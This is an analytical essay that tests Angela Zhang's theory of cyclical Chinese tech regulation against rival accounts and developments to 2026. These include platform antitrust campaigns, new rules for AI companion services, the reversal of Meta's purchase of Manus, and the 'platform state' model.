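Zhang calls the overall policy "bifurcated" because it combines strict control of information with friendly treatment of the industry in other respects. The strict control has a long history. In 2018, for example, app stores temporarily removed the news app Toutiao over inappropriate content, which its owner ByteDance blamed on its recommendation algorithm. The authorities then required human oversight to bring the app's content into line with socialist values. Mimi Zou and Lu Zhang, who study the Interim Measures as a response to risk, also find that the rules focus particularly on the safety and security of content.

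For chatbots, however, the two parts of the policy are hard to separate. Zhang notes that good Chinese-language text is scarce, so companies also train their models on foreign sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. They must then teach the models to avoid sensitive topics, which is harder when the training data are uncensored. Content control therefore makes it harder to develop the public services that the Interim Measures cover. Companies that sell AI to factories, banks or software developers benefit more from the leniency.

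Zhang's paper is not entirely consistent about how regulators weigh information control against development. It begins by describing strict information control, but concludes that regulators have in practice put development first. The 2026 campaign fits the opening description better.

Zhang expects the policy to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over foreign rivals. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and American developers face lawsuits over copyright, privacy and defamation. She compares legal burdens but does not measure their effect on costs or the speed of development. She expects the advantage to shrink as Chinese companies expand abroad and have to follow foreign rules. In an October 2023 newspaper column, she added that shielding large companies from accountability could entrench their position and eventually stifle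 innovation.

### The safety warning

Zhang's larger worry is regulatory lag. She doesn't think Chinese leaders are indifferent to the dangers of AI, and she expects them to act decisively once a danger is obvious. But many of the risks are uncertain, and the leaders may not recognise a serious problem until it is too late to reverse, because of the information deficit.

The exemption for research, internal use and business products helps the industry but leaves much of the technology without oversight. Security assessments focus mainly on content, and ethics reviews depend heavily on companies and universities policing themselves. Drawing on a 2023 report by the consultancy Concordia AI, Zhang writes that some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities. Those models were comparable to GPT-3.5, the system behind the original ChatGPT, so the finding is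 weak evidence of how developers test the much stronger models of 2026.

Zhang proposes international cooperation as a remedy, above all between China and the United States. She argues that American export controls work against this by pushing China towards technological self-sufficiency, which leaves the United States knowing less about Chinese AI and less able to reduce its risks.

The legal scholar Zhang Linghan describes Chinese regulation as much quicker. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), she writes that regulators have stepped in when particular uses of AI began to cause "tangible social concerns". The draft rules on generative AI, which came five months after ChatGPT, fit that description. The two scholars disagree less than they seem to, because Zhang Linghan is writing about harms that people can already see, while Angela Zhang most fears accidents that give little warning.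 Quick responses to visible problems offer limited reassurance about such accidents.

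## Does Chinese regulation really move in cycles?

In a 2024 Project Syndicate interview, Zhang said that Chinese regulation goes through "repeated cycles of policy easing and tightening". If she is right, enforcement should have loosened after the crackdown, letting new harms build up until the leaders ordered another sudden campaign. Under steady rule-making, agencies would instead publish drafts, take comments, announce start dates and enforce the rules at much the same pace in good years and bad.

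A third possibility is that each industry goes from leniency to regulation only once. Lizhi Liu, who studies Chinese e-commerce, describes the state's principle for new industries as "development first, regulation later" in China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu*. The crackdown fits this principle and a cycle equally well, so the years since 2022 are a better test between them.

### Creemers's rectification

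Rogier Creemers of Leiden University offers the strongest rival account. In *The Great Rectification* (2023), he argues that the authorities wanted both to fix existing problems and to reshape the platforms for a changing economy. He identifies six goals: managing macroeconomic risks, controlling content, addressing new social concerns, correcting market imbalances, limiting foreign risks and supporting technological development.

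He made a similar case in *The Dreary and the Dramatic* (2023), an essay for the website The China Story. The essay criticises Western commentary in general and came out a year before *High Wire*, so it is not a reply to Zhang.

Creemers's main evidence is that officials prepared many of the measures well before Jack Ma's speech. Work on the Personal Information Protection Law began in 2018. In 2019, according to The China Story essay, the State Council published a document that listed abuses by platforms and assigned particular ministries to deal with them. Many of the later rules also had precedents. Some extended banking or labour rules to platforms, and others resembled European laws on data and competition.

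He also objects to the phrase "tech crackdown". In a DigiChina (2023) forum on whether the campaign was over, he pointed out that robotics, semiconductors and biotech had largely escaped it, and that venture capital investment in Chinese technology had reached a record in 2021. He also thinks "crackdown" wrongly implies a temporary event. He cited SAMR's expanded antitrust bureau and saw no sign that any department meant to withdraw its rules.

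The 2019 document is a problem for Zhang's model. If the cabinet had already listed the platforms' abuses a year before the Ant affair, the leaders can't have been very ignorant of them. But the same cabinet kept promising tolerance until May 2020, so the document doesn't explain why strict enforcement began that autumn.

Creemers concedes that he found no clear evidence of much coordination between agencies, and he thinks SAMR used the campaign to gain attention and funding. In an essay for The Wire China, he criticised the CAC's fine of 8 billion yuan on Didi, which seemed to apply the law retroactively. The decision cited misconduct from 2015, three years before drafting began on the relevant legislation. This looks more like the work of Zhang's overreaching regulators than a carefully prepared reform.

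The two accounts are compatible for 2020–2022. Creemers better explains what the agencies wanted, and Zhang better explains how they behaved. Both can accept that the new rules would remain law afterwards, but Zhang would expect officials to stop enforcing them strictly until another crisis, while Creemers would expect continuous supervision and gradual amendment. A growing body of law is consistent with both accounts, so the test is how the agencies enforced the rules.

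### Platforms since 2022

Enforcement did loosen after the crackdown. Guan, Sun and Bao (2025), in *Growing Challenges of Internet Platforms Spur Calls for Reform*, describe the period that followed as fairly relaxed. China's leaders promised support for the digital economy at their economic conference in December 2022, Premier Li Qiang met platform companies in July 2023, and the government repeated the promise in its annual report in March 2024. An analyst at the consultancy Trivium China told the DigiChina forum that SAMR had signalled it would enforce the rules leniently.

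The relaxed period lasted roughly two years, compared with about a decade of leniency before 2020. In August 2024 regulators summoned e-commerce platforms over destructive price competition, which Chinese officials call "involution". In November the CAC began a campaign on algorithms, and SAMR acted against policies that let customers claim refunds without returning goods.

Pressure on the platforms rose much further in 2026.

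- **February:** SAMR summoned seven platforms, including Alibaba and Tencent, and warned them about aggressive promotions, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026). New antitrust compliance guidelines for platforms took effect the same month.
- **March:** Beijing's municipal market regulator and other departments summoned 12 platforms and publicised their violations.
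- **April:** Three national agencies' rules on platform pricing took effect. China Policy's *Beijing releases new rules to regulate internet platform pricing behaviour* gives them a term of five years.
- **June:** SAMR published ten draft rules on food-delivery subsidies.
- **July:** SAMR penalised the travel company Trip.com 5.179 billion yuan for abusing its dominance.
- **September:** Regulators opened investigations of a Meituan unit and an Alibaba unit, as reported in The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026).

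The March meeting applied a list of 49 prohibited practices in eight categories. The list seems to be a municipal document rather than a national one. Caixin's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) describes some of the conduct that prompted the campaign. One platform used automatic pricing to take control of hotels' room rates. In another case, forced discounts left a restaurant with 1.25 yuan from a plate of dumplings that normally sold for 18 yuan.

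SAMR also punished platforms for supervising their sellers poorly. In the first half of 2026, it fined seven platforms a total of nearly 3.6 billion yuan for allowing unqualified food businesses to operate, according to The Beijing News (2026). It also penalised the platforms' legal representatives and food-safety directors.

The Trip.com case is Zhang's best evidence of a second cycle. The company had pushed hotels into exclusive agreements, much as Alibaba had done with merchants before its fine in 2021. Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026) reports that platform commissions for guesthouses in Yunnan had risen from 8–10% several years earlier to 12–18%. The earlier crackdown had evidently not deterred a large company in a neighbouring market, and the harm was serious by the time SAMR acted.

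SAMR's handling of the case is closer to what Creemers would expect. It received complaints in 2025, opened an investigation in January 2026 and announced its findings in July. The penalty was a little over a quarter of Alibaba's. The food-delivery rules followed a market investigation, and Yin (2026) reports in *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms* that SAMR gave the public a month to comment. None of the actions listed above stopped a share offering or removed a major app from the app stores.

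Lawmaking continued throughout. A revised competition law with new offences for platforms took effect in October 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China*. In July 2026 SAMR and the commerce ministry proposed amendments that would extend the e-commerce law to areas such as delivery and payments, according to China Economic Net's *China Moves to Govern the Platform Economy It Built* (2026). Meanwhile the MIIT and six other departments published a three-year plan to support the platform economy, whereas in 2021 the agencies had mostly competed to punish platforms.

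Chen (2026), in *'Not a crackdown'*, reports that regulators were signalling more neutral enforcement than in 2021, though observers also saw an end to "administrative restraint". Both descriptions seem fair. SAMR has made campaigns part of its routine. It ran 16 special campaigns in the first half of 2026, and one of its directors, Wang Shizhong, called the effort against involution both an assault and a protracted war.

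The platform evidence supports a weaker version of Zhang's cycle. Enforcement loosened and then tightened, which one would not expect from Creemers's account alone. But the tightening took about two years and came with published rules, so it was much less sudden than in 2020. The causal link is also uncertain. Lenient enforcement may have let the price wars grow, but weak consumer demand and competition between large companies probably mattered at least as much.

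### Forecasts of an AI crackdown

Zhang expects AI regulation to follow the same course as China's earlier regulation of platforms. She told Project Syndicate that lenient AI regulation "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow". In her 2024 paper, she compares this danger with China's late responses to Covid-19, the 2021 energy crisis, property debt and population decline. She also fears that competition is leading AI companies to neglect safety.

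Yeo asks what conditions would cause a shift from leniency to strict intervention. Zhang's reasons for the present leniency, which she restates in *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, suggest some possibilities. Large job losses or a fraud on the scale of the peer-to-peer lending collapse could make AI a threat to social stability. An economic recovery would also make a crackdown less damaging. But Zhang doesn't say which conditions would have to change, so her forecast gives little idea of when a crackdown might come.

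Zhang predicts that American caution will restrain China because Chinese companies could lose their competitive edge under strict rules. Yeo's objection also rests on the CAC's use of golden shares to intervene in companies. Zhang's comments to Project Syndicate further complicate the argument. She said that China might copy Western efforts to strengthen oversight of large technology companies, and that American surveillance and claims over foreign data would probably lead it to tighten its rules on data transfers.

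American policy could therefore push China in either direction, depending on the subject. China's leniency towards generative AI is consistent with Zhang's argument, but it doesn't show that American caution was the cause, since China's economic weakness would have the same effect. Yeo's doubts are strongest where regulation does little to set China back in the technology race, as with chatbots that act as friends or lovers.

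### Three AI interventions

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, calls them the first national rules anywhere devoted to such services. The rules forbid providers from flattering users excessively, encouraging emotional dependence or offering virtual partners to minors. Providers must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and must contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user seems at risk of suicide.

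The CAC followed an ordinary procedure, publishing a draft in December 2025 and giving companies three months between the final text and its start date of 15 July. Roeingh describes worrying cases and a survey in which more than 20% of minors showed signs of dependence on AI, but no single scandal that forced the leaders to act. This counts against Zhang's expectation that officials wait for a crisis, at least where the harm is visible and involves sensitive matters such as children's welfare. Some observers also connect the rules to China's falling birth rate.

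The effect was still abrupt. Tencent closed the companion service in its Yuanbao app two weeks before the deadline, and Alibaba closed the one in Qianwen on the day of the deadline. ByteDance removed companions from Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users, and gave people three months to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang. Millions of users lost access to characters they had talked to for months or years.

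The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan, or about $29,000, so fines can't explain why such large companies withdrew. Regulators can also suspend a service, and the definition of "sustained emotional interaction" is vague enough to worry a provider of general chatbots. The closures fit Zhang's theory of law as a signal very well, but fit her cycle less well because the agencies gave notice and companion services could continue under the new rules.

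Progress on a national AI law has been much slower. The Carnegie Endowment (July 2023) thought China would probably release a comprehensive law in the following years, comparable in importance to the European Union's AI Act. The national legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that no official draft has appeared. Legislators did add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It directs the state to support innovation and strengthen ethics and safety supervision, but imposes no detailed duties.

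China's delay in passing a single AI law is poor evidence of either a coming crackdown or a general lack of regulation. Zhang Linghan regards quick, specific rules as China's alternative to such a law, and agencies can impose substantial duties without one, as they did in the companion measures. Angela Zhang could still reasonably treat the delay as a sign of leniency.

The third intervention concerned ownership. The Chinese authorities made the parties undo Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. In the Sinica podcast's *The Platform State*, host Kaiser Kuo cites the case and travel bans on leading AI researchers as examples of the state's "grabbing hand". The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* also lists cross-border technology deals among the targets of enforcement in 2026.

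This was industrial policy, meant to keep technology and skilled people under Chinese control, and had little to do with a regulator learning too late about harm to the public. For investors, though, the intervention resembled the Didi case, in which the state also acted after a company had completed a major transaction abroad. Creemers could explain both cases by the goal of limiting foreign risks. Zhang's model is more useful for explaining how the state acted, because it explains why companies have so little protection when the authorities object to a completed deal.

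Together, the three interventions show that the state can be strict about emotional dependence and foreign ownership while remaining lenient about model development. None of them amounts to a crackdown on China's leading AI developers. A single scale from lax to harsh describes the regulation of platforms fairly well, but it can't describe this mix of strictness and leniency.

### The platform state

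Zhang's recent work gives a more favourable account of Chinese policy. With her husband S. Alex Yang, a professor at London Business School, she argues that the Chinese state behaves like a platform company such as Apple or Nvidia. It sets standards and creates markets, and private companies compete within them. *The Rise of the Chinese Platform State* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) applies this idea to the global AI race.

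Yang and Zhang want to explain, among other things, why China dominates industries in which many of its companies make little money. Chinese companies control more than 80% of the solar panel supply chain, although many are struggling financially. In the version of the essay titled *China scaling AI like platform company* (2026), Yang and Zhang answer that the whole system benefits through lower costs, shared supply chains and faster learning. The state can therefore accept low profits and many failures. More than 400 electric-car makers have left the market since 2018, according to Sinica.

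Zhang summarises the strategy as "grow, govern, and guard" in The Innovator's *Angela Zhang On How China Emulates Platform Companies*. The state first attracts companies and customers, for example by giving electric cars free parking or buying humanoid robots before their uses are clear. It then sets rules to manage conflicts between participants. Once an industry matures, the state tries to stop data, talent and technology from leaving the country, as in the reversal of the Manus sale.

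The authors distinguish generative AI, which the state regulates lightly, from physical AI such as robots, drones and self-driving cars. Physical AI needs data from real-world use, so the state plays a much larger part in developing it. It issues permits, runs pilot programmes and organises common standards. Baidu received China's first permits for fully driverless commercial taxis in 2022, and within three years Chinese companies had expanded to more than 20 cities in China. The authorities also brought together more than 120 companies, universities and industry groups to develop standards for humanoid robots.

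Chinese regulation can help an industry grow, and some of it also keeps competitors out. According to Yang and Zhang, new controls on sending automotive data abroad have delayed Tesla's driver-assistance systems in China. Detailed rules can favour Chinese companies more than having no rules would, so these effects don't fit a simple contrast between leniency and crackdown.

The platform state seems to conflict with Zhang's earlier dynamic pyramid model, which depends on leaders learning of problems too late. According to Sinica's summary of her conversation with Yang, an ecosystem of private companies solves the information deficit of command-and-control government. If that were true in general, the pyramid model would lose its main explanation for sudden reversals.

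The two ideas are easier to reconcile if they concern different kinds of information. Officials can learn from competition which products sell, which methods are cheap and which companies deserve further support. But competition gives companies no reason to report that their products are dangerous or that they mistreat workers. Zhang's 2024 warning about competition and AI safety suggests that competition may even make such problems worse. The state could therefore become very good at finding successful technologies but still discover their harms late.

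The accounts also differ in how they treat policy swings. *High Wire* presents volatility as a damaging result of hierarchy. In the Sinica conversation, Zhang and Yang discuss "overshooting", a strategy from control theory in which a government deliberately pushes a sector past its target and then corrects the excess. They apply it to industries where the state encouraged too many companies to enter and later had to restrain their price wars. This plausibly describes electric cars but would be a generous account of the Ant affair, and it risks treating any mistake the government later corrects as a strategy.

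Zhang gives a partial answer in her interview with The Innovator, although she doesn't compare the two models there. She lists a tightly coupled bureaucracy and low resistance to the state among China's strengths, because they let the government act quickly. In *High Wire*, the same traits help produce the crackdowns. She seems to think that hierarchy lets the state build or damage an industry quickly. She adds that the state has become more capable through practice, which would be a reason to expect smaller swings in future.

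She also describes how the state can learn about companies directly by investing in them. China's National AI Fund bought less than 0.3% of the AI developer DeepSeek, but it was the only investor in that funding round to receive voting rights. Zhang thinks the government wanted to understand what the company was doing and to encourage it to work with Chinese chips. Such a stake could reduce the state's information deficit about one important developer. But a fund that wants to increase demand for domestic chips may not look hard for safety problems or be eager to report them.
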